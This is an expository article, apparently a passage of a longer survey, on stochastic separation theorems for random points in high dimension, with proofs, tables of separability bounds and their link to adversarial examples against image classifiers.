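# Stochastic separation theorems and the adversarial vulnerability of classifiers

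## What does a reader need to know first about hyperplanes, high dimensions and adversarial examples?

A stochastic separation theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that a hyperplane, which is a flat surface, can separate one random point from all the others in a set. In high dimension that probability can stay close to 1 even when the set is enormous. Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin, mathematicians then at the University of Leicester, developed these theorems with their co-authors as a way to correct the mistakes of AI systems with little computation. The theorems rest on a few facts about hyperplanes and about where volume lies in high dimension. The same facts bear on adversarial vulnerability, the tendency of classifiers to change their answer when someone alters an input by an amount too small to matter to a person.

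### Classifiers, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each vector. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the vector holds an image's pixel values and the function returns one of k labels. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates, so the dimension n is 784. The classifier divides this space into labelled regions, and the surfaces where regions with different labels meet form the decision boundary.

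The margin of a point is its Euclidean distance to the decision boundary, which is also the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *DeepFool* (2015), which presents a method for computing small adversarial perturbations, defines an adversarial perturbation as this smallest one. A linear classifier labels x by the sign of (w, x) + b, where (w, x) is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Its boundary is a hyperplane, and the margin of x is |(w, x) + b| / ‖w‖. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers have to search for the nearest point where the label changes.

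An adversarial example is an input that lies within a specified small distance t of a correctly classified input but that the classifier labels differently. A correctly classified point therefore has an adversarial example at scale t when its margin is smaller than t. The definition assumes that a change of size t does not alter the true class. This assumption concerns pictures and how people see them, so it cannot be derived from geometry.

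The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a label they had chosen in advance. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell apart from the original by eye. In one demonstration, the network AlexNet labelled every photograph in a column of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel intensities running from 0 to 1.

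The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image network, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, choosing each direction from the gradient of the network's error. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person still sees the same panda.

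Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples using only a hyperplane. If an attacker moves each of the n coordinates by a small amount s, in the direction of the sign of the matching weight, the score (w, x) grows by s × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The total effect therefore grows with n, even though each coordinate changes only slightly. They tested this on logistic regression, a model whose boundary is a single hyperplane. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25, a change that leaves the digits legible. Part of the growth with n comes from measuring the change one coordinate at a time, since a shift of s in every coordinate has Euclidean length s√n, which also grows with n. For digits of 784 pixels, a shift of 0.25 per pixel has Euclidean length 7. A fair test of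 vulnerability compares this length with the length of the input.

### What one hyperplane can separate

A hyperplane in n dimensions is the set of points x for which (w, x) = c, where w is a fixed vector and c is a fixed number. In the plane, it is a line. A hyperplane separates a set X from a set Y when (w, x) > c for every x in X and (w, y) < c for every y in Y.

If n + 1 points in n-dimensional space do not all lie on one hyperplane, they are the corners of a simplex, the general form of the triangle and the tetrahedron. A hyperplane can separate any group of these corners from the rest, so with this few points, two classes are separable however the points are labelled.

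Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more. Give each of M points one of two labels, which can happen in 2^M ways, and assume general position, meaning that the points have no accidental alignments. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the result by adding points one at a time. If some hyperplane that separates the old points can pass through the new one, a slight nudge puts the new point on either side, and the old labelling gives rise to two separable labellings. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Repeating the step leads to the number of separable labellings,

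2 × [C(M−1, 0) + C(M−1, 1) + … + C(M−1, n)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. (Orhan counts hyperplanes through the origin, and the freedom to shift the hyperplane acts as one extra dimension.) All labellings are separable up to M = n + 1 and exactly half at M = 2(n + 1). After that the share collapses. For 400 points in 100 dimensions, fewer than one labelling in a billion billion is separable.

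Cover's count includes all labellings of a set of M points, but separating each single point from the rest involves only M divisions of the set. Whether those M divisions are separable depends on where the points lie, so they may all be separable even in a huge set. For example, with four points in general position in the plane, a line can always separate 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, the two failures are the labellings that pair opposite corners, so a line can still cut off any single point. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the two failures are the labellings that give the inner point one label and the outer points the other, so no line can cut off the inner point.

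The convex hull of a finite set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. A hyperplane can separate one point from the rest exactly when that point is a corner of the hull. If the points are random, the chance that one lies inside the hull of the others, and so can't be separated, depends on the dimension.

### Where volume lies in high dimension

Shrinking an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 to radius r multiplies its volume by r^n, so the share of the volume outside radius r is 1 − r^n. The proofs in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) start from this fact. With r = 0.95, the share within 5% of the surface is about 10% for a disc, 14% for an ordinary ball, 40% for n = 10 and 99.4% for n = 100. A point drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball is therefore almost always close to the surface, where other points are unlikely to surround it.

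This is the simplest case of concentration of measure, the tendency of probability in high dimensions to gather near thin sets. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, trace the idea to the statistical physics of Maxwell and Gibbs and to Paul Lévy, who put it in a very general form. If a function on the unit sphere never changes by more than the distance moved, the probability that its value at a random point differs from its median by s or more is at most 2 exp(−ns²/2). With n = 1,000 and s = 0.1, the bound is about 0.013, so the function is nearly constant over nearly the whole sphere.

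The inner product with a fixed unit vector is such a function, and its median is 0. Two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions therefore have an inner product between −0.1 and 0.1 with probability at least 0.986, which means the angle between them is within six degrees of a right angle. A bound that Gorban and Tyukin quote implies that, with probability 0.99, every pair among about seven billion random vectors in 10,000 dimensions will be this close to orthogonal.

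Near-orthogonality makes margins small relative to the length of x. If a hyperplane through the origin has a normal w that points in a random direction, the margin of x is |(w, x)| / ‖w‖, and by the same inequality it is below 3‖x‖/√n with probability at least 0.977. In 10,000 dimensions that bound is 3% of the length of x. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove something similar for convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, with random weights. One step along the gradient changes the label with probability at least 0.95, and for inputs whose entries are mostly not close to zero, the step has length of order ‖x‖/√n. The proof assumes a fixed depth, a smooth activation function and limits on the widths of the layers. Because the networks are untrained, the theorem shows the effect of architecture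 and dimension alone and does not settle how a trained network behaves.

### Centring, whitening and the Fisher discriminant

Unlike points that fill a ball, real data have coordinates that come in different units and vary together, and the points may cluster far from the origin. Gorban and Tyukin therefore prepare the data before looking for a hyperplane. They first centre the data by subtracting the mean from every point. They then compute the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, and drop the directions in which the data hardly vary, keeping m of the original n. Finally, they multiply the remaining data by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. This step, called whitening, gives the data variance 1 in every direction and removes correlations. A distribution with mean zero and identity covariance, as the data now have, is called isotropic. The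 low-variance directions must be dropped before whitening because whitening divides by the spread in each direction, which would amplify any noise in them.

The Fisher discriminant, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, separates two classes with a hyperplane whose normal is the inverse covariance matrix times the difference between the class means. When one class is a single point x and the other is a large centred data set, that difference is in effect x. After whitening, the covariance matrix drops out and the normal is x itself. This leads to the definition on which the theorems rest. For a threshold α with 0 < α ≤ 1, the point x is Fisher separable from y when

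(x, y) < α(x, x).

The hyperplane is perpendicular to the line from the origin to x and crosses it a fraction α of the way from the origin. The point y lies on the same side of the hyperplane as the origin.

The Fisher hyperplane is attractive because it requires no search. A support vector machine searches for the separating hyperplane with the widest gap, and its worst-case computing time grows with the cube of the number of points. The computing time for the Fisher discriminant grows in proportion to that number. Fisher-separable points are also linearly separable, so any lower bound on the probability of Fisher separability also holds for linear separability. The bound may be pessimistic, because another hyperplane can succeed where the Fisher hyperplane fails.

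The number m of directions that remain after the preparation is a first estimate of the intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions in which the data vary. It can be far smaller than the number of recorded attributes. Suppose 1,000 sensors all record the same temperature, each on its own scale. Every record is a point in 1,000 dimensions, but all the records lie on one line, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Of any three distinct points on a line, one lies between the other two, and no hyperplane can separate it from them. Putting n = 1,000 into the formulas for random points in a ball would therefore give a badly wrong answer. Counting directions of variance is a rough method because it only detects whether the data lie near a flat subspace. A curve that winds through 100 coordinates varies in one dimension, but the count can be 100.

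### From convex hulls to adversarial examples

Geometers studied the corners of random sets well before anyone applied this work to classifiers. Bárány and Füredi (1988) showed in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* that if fewer than roughly 2^(n/2) points are drawn uniformly from an n-dimensional ball, the probability that all of them are corners of their convex hull tends to 1 as n grows.

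Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, described the same effect for Gaussian points whose number is proportional to the dimension. In this case, every point lies on the boundary of the hull, and so does the whole line segment between a typical pair. They also ran millions of computations with other kinds of random matrices and saw abrupt changes in the geometry where the Gaussian theory predicts them. They left open the problem of which distributions share this behaviour.

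The later work began from an engineering need to correct the errors of a system already in use without retraining it. For this, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, needed a simple rule that picks out an error without affecting correct behaviour. They proved that in a 50-dimensional ball a random point is separable from a billion others with probability about 0.996. They already mention adversarial images in the introduction as one well-known kind of error.

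A year later Gorban and Tyukin extended the result to points with independent, bounded coordinates. In *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin reported an answer to a general problem that Donoho and Tanner had published in 2009. Error correction remained the purpose. According to *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021), all the stochastic separation theorems arose from the search for rules that can tell errors from normal operation, given one or a few labelled errors.

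Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) made adversarial examples a separate subject of the programme in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They also studied what they named stealth attacks, in which the attacker makes a small change to the AI system itself and leaves the inputs unchanged.

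## Why can a random point be cut off from an enormous set by one hyperplane?

The Fisher hyperplane of x fails to cut x off from a point y only when x lies in a particular ball determined by y. In high dimension this ball has so little volume that the balls for all the points of an enormous set together still cover almost none of the space. A random x therefore lies outside all of them with probability close to 1, provided that its distribution does not concentrate probability in regions of small volume.

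### The excluded ball

Recall that x is Fisher separable from y with threshold α when (x, y) < α(x, x). The pair is inseparable when (x, y) ≥ α(x, x). To find the points x for which this happens, hold y fixed, divide by α and rearrange:

(x, x) − (x, y)/α ≤ 0.

Adding ‖y‖²/(4α²) to both sides completes the square:

‖x − y/(2α)‖² ≤ (‖y‖/(2α))².

So x is inseparable from y exactly when it lies in the ball with centre y/(2α) and radius ‖y‖/(2α), called the excluded ball of y. One diameter of this ball runs from the origin to y/α. With α = 1 it ends at y, and with α = 0.8 it ends at 1.25y. A smaller α therefore excludes more points, but it also puts the hyperplane further from x, which leaves a wider margin.

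Inseparability is not symmetric. Suppose y = 2x, so y points in the same direction as x but is twice as long. Then (x, y) = 2(x, x), so x is inseparable from y. But (y, x) is only half of (y, y), so y is separable from x for every α above 1/2. The theory therefore uses ordered pairs, of which M points form M(M − 1).

For any point y in the unit ball, the excluded ball has radius at most 1/(2α), so its volume is at most (1/(2α))^n × V_n, where V_n is the volume of the unit ball. With α = 0.8, this bound is 39% of the unit disc in two dimensions, 0.9% of the unit ball in ten dimensions and about 4 × 10⁻²¹ of it in a hundred. The bound is useful only for α above 1/2, because at α = 1/2 the excluded ball can be as large as the unit ball. Smaller thresholds need other proofs, which exist for particular distributions.

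### The prototype theorem and its proof

*Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov, Grechuk and two colleagues, 2018) turned this volume estimate into a theorem. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) presents it as the prototype of most stochastic separation theorems.

Let Y be any finite set of points in the n-dimensional unit ball. Let x be a random point in the same ball whose probability density never exceeds

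C / (r^n V_n),

where C is a positive constant and 1/(2α) < r < 1. If the number of points in Y satisfies

|Y| < η(2rα)^n / C,

then, with probability above 1 − η, x is Fisher separable with threshold α from every point of Y.

The density condition allows the density of x to be up to C times 1/(r^n V_n), which is the density of a uniform distribution on a ball of radius r. The distribution of x does not have to be uniform or symmetric, and the coordinates of x can depend on each other.

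The proof starts with the volume of a single excluded ball, which is at most (1/(2α))^n V_n. The probability that x lands in a region is at most the volume of the region times the highest density of x. Multiplying the two bounds cancels V_n, so the probability that x lands in the excluded ball of a given y is at most

(1/(2α))^n × C/r^n = C/(2rα)^n.

Since r is greater than 1/(2α), 2rα is greater than 1, so this probability shrinks exponentially with n. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that x lands in any of the |Y| excluded balls is therefore at most |Y| × C/(2rα)^n. By the condition on |Y|, this is less than η, which completes the proof.

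Grechuk and colleagues give an example with α = 0.8, r = 0.75, C = 1 and η = 0.01. Here 2rα = 1.2, so the theorem applies to sets with fewer than 0.01 × 1.2^n points. The table shows this limit and the highest density that x may have, relative to the uniform density on the unit ball. The last column shows the limit when every point of a random set must be separable from every other, which needs a further argument.

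| Dimension n | Highest relative density of x | Limit on the size of Y, for one random x | Limit on the size of a whole separable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.8 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 91 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10¹² | 828,180 | 910 |
| 200 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10¹³ | 8.2 × 10⁶ |
| 1,000 | 8.6 × 10¹²⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.9 × 10³⁸ |

At n = 10 the limit is below one point, so the theorem is vacuous. At n = 50 it covers a set of 90 points, and at n = 100 a set of more than 800,000. The limit grows slowly at first because each dimension adds only 20%, and about the first 25 dimensions are needed to offset the 1% failure rate.

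The density column shows how far x may depart from uniformity. In 100 dimensions, its density can in places be three trillion times the uniform density. If x were uniform in the whole ball, the limit on the size of Y would be 0.01 × 1.6^100, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ points, which is three trillion times the limit of 828,180. Allowing x to be more concentrated by some factor reduces the admissible size of Y by the same factor. The constant C also reduces it, but C does not grow with n, so its effect soon becomes negligible. In this example, adding 38 dimensions offsets an increase in C from 1 to 1,000.

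### Only x has to be random

The theorem places no statistical condition on Y. The points of Y may form clusters or lie along a line, and an adversary may even have placed them to block as many positions of x as possible. In the worst case the excluded balls are large and do not overlap, and the union bound already allows for this.

The point x must be random given Y, meaning that its density still obeys the bound once the positions of all the points of Y are known. An opponent who can place a point after seeing x needs only one to break the separation, since y = αx gives (x, y) = α(x, x). An opponent who knows Y and can choose x can put it at the centre of an excluded ball. The theorem therefore covers inputs that arise at random, but not inputs that an attacker selects.

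In the original theorem that Gorban and Tyukin published in 2017, all M points are independent and uniform in the unit ball, and the randomness does its work differently. Choose a radius s below 1. The point x is longer than s with probability 1 − s^n. The hyperplane perpendicular to x at distance s from the origin cuts a cap off the ball. This cap fits inside half a ball of radius √(1 − s²), so each of the other points lands in it with probability at most (1 − s²)^(n/2)/2. Adding up the ways to fail, they find that x is separable from the other M − 1 points with probability at least

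1 − s^n − (M − 1)(1 − s²)^(n/2)/2.

In this proof the other points must be random because they have to fall outside the cap of x, whereas in the prototype theorem only x has to be random, since it is x that must fall outside the other points' excluded balls.

The change is useful for error correction, where Y would be a record of situations that a system handled correctly, perhaps collected over years from several sources, and x would be a new error. No one could reasonably assume that all of these are independent draws from one distribution. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* credits Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, with the remark that real data streams are far from this ideal.

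Separating one point from a set is also a different task from separating two classes. In *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, Zhang (2026) points out that the theorems concern points within a single data set and cannot be applied directly to, say, images of cats and images of dogs. Zhang proposes a theorem for two classes with independent coordinates, different means and a total variance that stays below a constant as n grows. According to the theorem, projecting the data onto a typical direction in high enough dimension separates the classes with high probability, as long as the projected means differ.

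These conditions are too weak for that conclusion. Suppose the first coordinate is normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, with mean 0 in one and 0.1 in the other, and all other coordinates are zero. Every condition holds, yet the classes overlap almost entirely in any direction and in any dimension. The proof treats the gap between the projected means as fixed, but along a random direction the gap shrinks with n as fast as the spread of the data does. Separating classes requires an assumption about how far apart they are relative to their spread, which the theorems about single points do not provide.

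### Smeared absolute continuity

The density bound in the prototype theorem is a version of a broader condition that *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* introduces as smeared absolute continuity (SmAC). A distribution is absolutely continuous when every set of zero volume has zero probability. This is of little use in high dimension, because a set can have positive volume and still be extremely small. SmAC also requires that sets of exponentially small volume have exponentially small probability.

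The general form holds for M random points with any joint distribution if there are constants A > 0, 0 < B < 1 and C > 0 that do not depend on n or M and satisfy the following condition. For every convex set S of volume at most A^n V_n, each point lies inside the unit ball and outside S with probability at least 1 − CB^n, whatever the positions of the other points.

In the bounded-density form, the density of each point, given the positions of the others, is at most C/(r^n V_n) for some constants C and r > 0. This implies the general form, because the probability of S is at most its volume times the highest density. This product is C(A/r)^n, which equals CB^n when A = Br. The general form is more permissive because it lets points fall outside the ball and lets the density be very high in places, so long as the probability involved is exponentially small. It also needs to hold only for convex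 sets and for a single value of A, which may be tiny.

Both forms contain two separate restrictions, and dropping either one can make separation fail.

The restriction to a ball rules out heavy tails. The radius of an excluded ball is proportional to ‖y‖, so a point far from the origin excludes a large region. Suppose x is uniform in the unit ball in 100 dimensions, a single y lies at distance 10 from the origin, and α = 1. The length of x is close to 1, so x is inseparable from y when the cosine of the angle between them is above about 0.1, which happens about 16% of the time. A point y inside the unit ball would exclude at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume. Rescaling does not help. Dividing all the points by 10 preserves the Fisher inequality and brings y into the unit ball, but it also confines x to a ball of radius 0.1, where its density is far too high for the prototype theorem.

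The limit on density rules out localised distributions, which put most of their probability in a set of exponentially small volume. Let y have length 1 and let x be uniform in the ball of radius 1/2 centred at y/2. With α = 1 this is the excluded ball of y, so the single point y makes x inseparable with probability 1 in every dimension. The density of x has C = 1 and r = 1/2, and the prototype theorem stops applying at that value of r. The condition r > 1/(2α) therefore cannot be relaxed at α = 1 for arbitrary Y. Moving the origin to the mean of x would fix this case, which shows why the data should be centred first.

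Data with low intrinsic dimension violate the density condition. If x always lies in a k-dimensional subspace through the origin, it has no n-dimensional density. The theorem still holds within the subspace, because (x, y) depends only on the projection of y onto it, but the exponent is then k. With the constants used in the table, 1,000 recorded attributes and k = 10 give a vacuous limit of 0.06 points instead of 1.5 × 10⁷⁷.

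### Distributions that satisfy SmAC but not the prototype theorem

The bounded-density form of SmAC allows any positive r, whereas the prototype theorem requires r above 1/(2α), which is at least 1/2. Some ordinary distributions meet only the weaker condition. For example, a cube with side 2/√n just fits into the unit ball, and the uniform distribution on it satisfies the density bound only for r below √(2/(πe)), or about 0.484, which is slightly too small for the prototype theorem.

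Another example is perturbed data, where each of M fixed points within distance 1 − ε of the origin, however clustered, is replaced by a random point from the ball of radius ε around it. The density bound then holds with C = 1 and r = ε, so the data satisfy SmAC no matter how small ε is, but the prototype theorem covers them only for ε above 1/(2α).

For such cases, *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* proves a theorem about linear separability by any hyperplane. The proof replaces the excluded balls with the convex hull of the other points, since any point outside that hull is separable from them. By a known bound, if c is slightly above 1 and n is large enough, the hull of c^n points in the unit ball occupies less than (3√(log c))^n of the ball, wherever the points are. This is below A^n when c is close enough to 1. Because the hull is convex, SmAC then makes it exponentially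 unlikely that the remaining point falls inside. Summing this probability over all M points shows that the whole set is linearly separable with high probability if M ≤ ab^n, for constants a > 0 and b > 1. The theorem is stated for independent and identically distributed points, but the proof needs only the conditional bound in the definition of SmAC. The result answered the question that Donoho and Tanner had left open.

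This generality makes the bound much weaker. The base b is never more than 1.05, and for perturbed data with ε = 0.1 it is about 1.001, so the admissible number of points doubles only about every 600 dimensions. The constant a also depends on a threshold dimension whose value the proof does not give. The theorem establishes exponential growth, but an engineer cannot use it to calculate how many points a 200-dimensional system can handle.

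Fisher separability can survive below r = 1/2 too, though it takes a different proof. Many high-dimensional distributions concentrate in a thin shell, where every length lies between two close values r₁ and r₂. Suppose that x and y are both in the shell and that x is inseparable from y with α = 1, so that (x, y) ≥ (x, x). Then

‖y − x‖² = ‖y‖² − 2(x, y) + ‖x‖² ≤ ‖y‖² − ‖x‖² ≤ r₂² − r₁².

So y has to lie within √(r₂² − r₁²) of x. For a shell between 0.99 and 1.01, this distance is 0.2, much less than the radius of about 1/2 that the excluded ball would have. Gorban and Tyukin had used this approach in 2017 for points in a cube with independent coordinates, including uniformly distributed points. The density condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for Fisher separability.

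### From one point to every point

The results so far concern separating a single random point x from a set Y. A stronger requirement is that every point of a random set F be separable from all the others. Earlier proofs of this for different distributions used the same argument, and Grechuk and colleagues state the common principle as a separate theorem.

Let F be a random set of M points. Suppose that, for any two of its points x and y, the probability that x is inseparable from y is at most f(n, α). If

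M(M − 1) f(n, α) < η,

then the expected number of inseparable pairs in F is less than η, and F is Fisher separable with probability above 1 − η.

The proof bounds the expected number of inseparable ordered pairs. Each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs is inseparable with probability at most f(n, α), so by linearity of expectation the expected number is at most M(M − 1) f(n, α), which is below η. Whenever F fails to be separable, at least one pair is inseparable, so the probability of failure is at most the expected number of inseparable pairs, and so is below η.

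Solving the condition for M gives

M < 1/2 + √(1/4 + η/f(n, α)),

and in practice the simpler condition M ≤ √(η/f(n, α)) loses almost nothing. For points that satisfy the prototype theorem's density bound, f(n, α) = C/(2rα)^n, and the limit becomes √(η(2rα)^n/C). This is exactly the square root of the limit for a single x. In the example with n = 100, the limit drops from 828,180 points to 910.

The square root appears because a single x can fail in |Y| ways, but a set of M points can fail in about M² ways. Similarly, it takes 253 other people before one of them probably shares your birthday, but only 23 people before two of them probably share one. Gorban and Tyukin's 2017 bounds show the same drop. With s = 1/√2, n = 100 and a failure probability of 1%, they allow about 22 trillion points when one of them must be separable from the rest, and about 2.7 million when all of them must be. The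 limit still grows exponentially with n, but at half the rate, so separating every point in a set takes about twice as many dimensions as separating one point from a set of the same size.

### Why the points need not be independent

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even when the terms depend on each other. The pair-counting theorem therefore needs only a bound for each pair, and the points do not have to be independent or follow the same distribution. The prototype theorem's density condition holds if each point's density stays below C/(r^n V_n) for any given positions of the others.

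This condition allows a good deal of dependence, such as a distribution that drifts over time or shifts in response to earlier points, but it excludes near-copies. If one record almost determines the next, as with successive frames of a video, the conditional density of the second is very large and the condition fails. The conclusion fails too, because with α = 0.8, two points of equal length are inseparable whenever the angle between them is less than 37 degrees, and the angle between a picture and its slightly altered copy is much smaller.

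Grechuk and colleagues also prove a theorem for dependent points in the cube [0, 1]^n, measuring positions from the cube's centre. They assume that, once y is known, the coordinates of x are independent and have an average variance of at least σ². No point of the cube is further than √n/2 from its centre, so the squared radius of the excluded ball is at most n/(16α²). The expected squared distance of x from any fixed point, including the centre of that ball, is at least nσ². This squared distance is a sum of n independent terms, so it rarely falls far below its expected value. If σ² is greater than 1/(16α²), x will therefore typically lie outside the ball.

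With α = 1, σ = 0.4 and n = 500, this theorem guarantees with 99% probability that more than 300,000 dependent points are all separable. For independent points with a common mean and the same σ, their related bound allows about 4 × 10¹⁶. Much of this gap arises because the theorem for dependent points has to allow for the worst possible position of y. When the points are independent, y is usually in a harmless position.

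### Counting failures instead of asking whether there are any

If F is separable with probability 99%, the remaining 1% of cases might involve one inseparable pair or exponentially many. A bound on the expected number of inseparable pairs makes the second possibility very unlikely. If the expected number is below η, the probability of k or more inseparable pairs is below η/k. With η = 0.01, the probability of a hundred or more is below one in ten thousand. Grechuk and colleagues note that several earlier theorems, including the one for points in a cube, can be strengthened in this way without changing their conditions.

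The count is also useful when a set is too large to guarantee that every point is separable. In the example with n = 100, suppose there are 91,000 points, a hundred times the limit for a separable set. The same calculation bounds the expected number of inseparable pairs by 100, out of more than eight billion. On average, then, at most 100 of the points, or about 0.1%, are inseparable from some other point, and the rest can each be separated from all the others.

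If one hyperplane leaves a few points on the same side as x, a second can often separate x from them. Gorban and Tyukin observe that this is possible when at most n − 1 points in general position remain, and that the second hyperplane can be perpendicular to the first. For 7 × 10¹⁶ uniform points in a 100-dimensional ball, their cap estimate allows an average of about 31 points on x's side, so it gives no useful guarantee for one hyperplane. With two, they show that the probability of failing to separate x is below 5 × 10⁻⁹.

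If the points are independent and share one distribution, and f(n, α) is the true probability that a pair is inseparable rather than an upper bound, then the expected number of inseparable pairs is exactly M(M − 1) f(n, α). Finding the largest M that keeps this number below η therefore requires calculating only one probability for two random points, and the answer depends heavily on their distribution.

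## How many points can be separated, and for which distributions?

Grechuk and colleagues calculate the exact probability that two random points form an inseparable pair for the uniform distribution in a ball, the standard normal and the multivariate exponential distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖). From this probability they find the largest M that keeps the expected number of such pairs below η. For wider classes of distributions, they prove guarantees that hold for every distribution in the class.

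The table compares these limits for independent points from one distribution, with α = 1 and η = 0.01. In every row, M grows roughly as exp(bn), so the exponent b measures how fast the limit rises with dimension.

| Distribution | Exponent b | M at n = 100 | M at n = 200 | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | 0.347 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | exact |
| Uniform in a cube | 0.233 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | guarantee with the best possible b |
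| Standard normal | 0.173 | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | exact |
| Multivariate exponential | 0.131 | 203,805 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | exact |
| Any isotropic strongly log-concave, γ = 0.8 | 0.1 | 692 | 1.2 × 10⁷ | guarantee for the class |
| Any log-concave that depends only on ‖x‖ | 0.07 | 109 | 120,260 | guarantee for the class |

M doubles with every two extra dimensions in a ball, every four for the normal distribution, and every five or slightly more for the exponential. For a set of 10,000 points to be separable with 99% probability, 33 dimensions are enough in a ball, but the normal distribution needs about 59 and the exponential about 78.

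The exact limits cannot be improved. In August 2026, Zhang still described the 2020 results as the tight bounds for finite dimension.

### Ball, normal and exponential distributions

The ball is the easiest case. With α = 1, the excluded ball of y has radius ‖y‖/2 and fills a fraction (‖y‖/2)^n of the unit ball. For a uniform random y, the average of ‖y‖^n is 1/2, so a pair is inseparable with probability exactly 1/2^(n+1). The condition on M becomes M(M − 1) < η2^(n+1), which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ points at n = 100. Gorban and Tyukin's 2017 estimate was 2.7 million.

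For the standard normal distribution, rotation invariance reduces the problem to one dimension. Hold x fixed and turn the coordinate axes so that x points along the first. The turned y still has a standard normal distribution, so its first coordinate g is an ordinary normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever x is. Since (x, y) = ‖x‖g, the pair is inseparable exactly when g ≥ α‖x‖. A normal variable exceeds s with probability at most exp(−s²/2), so for this x the probability of failure is at most

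exp(−α²‖x‖²/2).

Now average over x. The exponential splits into a product with one factor for each coordinate, and the average of exp(−α²x₁²/2) for a standard normal x₁ is 1/√(1 + α²). Multiplying n such factors gives

P(x is inseparable from y) ≤ (1 + α²)^(−n/2).

By the pair-counting theorem, M = √η (1 + α²)^(n/4) points are then separable with probability above 1 − η. At n = 100 and α = 1, this is about 3.4 million. Grechuk and colleagues calculate the probability exactly, using the fact that ‖x‖²/g² follows an F-distribution up to a constant factor, and get a limit of 14 million. The simple bound has the right exponent, (1/4) log(1 + α²), and is too small only by a factor that grows as the fourth root of n.

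The three distributions differ in how much the lengths of their points vary. A pair fails at α = 1 when ‖x‖/‖y‖ is at most the cosine of the angle between x and y. In high dimension that angle is almost always close to 90 degrees, so a pair can fail only if the angle is unusually small, x is unusually short compared with y, or both. In 100 dimensions the standard deviation of the length is about 1% of its mean for the ball, 7% for the normal distribution and 10% for the exponential, so short points are much rarer in the ball. The formulas also give the most likely way for a pair to fail, in which the angle is closer to 90 degrees when the lengths vary more. In the ball, x is about 0.71 times as long as y and lies 45 degrees from it. The figures are 0.58 and 55 degrees for the normal distribution, and 0.5 and 60 degrees for the exponential.

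Lower thresholds reduce all these numbers. At n = 100 and α = 0.8, the limit is about 2.2 billion points for the ball, 93,806 for the normal distribution and 6,662 for the exponential.

The exact calculation for the ball averages over y and counts only the part of each excluded ball that lies inside the unit ball, so it also covers thresholds of 1/2 and below, where the volume argument breaks down. At α = 1/2 and n = 200, it allows 661,243 points, while the volume bound allows 0.14. When α is below about 0.71, the most likely inseparable pair is two points close to the surface, with an angle between them whose cosine is α.

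### Spherical layers

Sidorov and Zolotykh (2020), in *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer*, draw points uniformly from the layer of the ball between radius r and radius 1. They prove that a random point is linearly separable from M others with probability above 1 − M/2^n, and that a set of M points is linearly separable with probability above 1 − M(M − 1)/2^n. Neither bound depends on r.

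The proof uses the excluded balls of the points for α = 1. These balls together cover the convex hull of the set, so a random point outside all of them is linearly separable from the set. Each excluded ball contains a smaller ball of diameter r that lies inside the removed core, so the part of the excluded ball in the layer has volume at most (1 − r^n)V_n/2^n. The layer has volume (1 − r^n)V_n, so each excluded ball fills at most 1/2^n of it.

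Sidorov and Zolotykh state their theorems for linear separability, but the same proof establishes Fisher separability. For the full ball, the exact Fisher calculation is better by a factor of two, since the expected number of inseparable pairs is M(M − 1)/2^(n+1).

Their experiments compared linear and Fisher separability, with 60 trials in each dimension. For one random point and a set of 10,000, the two occurred with similar frequency. For whole sets of 1,000 or 10,000 points, linear separability appeared at noticeably lower dimensions than Fisher separability. Searching for the best hyperplane therefore helps mainly when every point must be separable and the dimension is only just high enough.

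Removing a small core from the ball hardly changes the limit on the number of points, because the most likely inseparable pairs involve a point x at 0.71 of the ball's radius, which stays in the layer. A larger core removes those pairs, so a bound that ignores the core's radius r becomes too low. Sidorov and Zolotykh show that in high dimension, for r above about 0.87, an older Fisher bound, √η/(1 − r²)^(n/4), allows more points than theirs.

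### Why log-concavity alone gives only exp(b√n)

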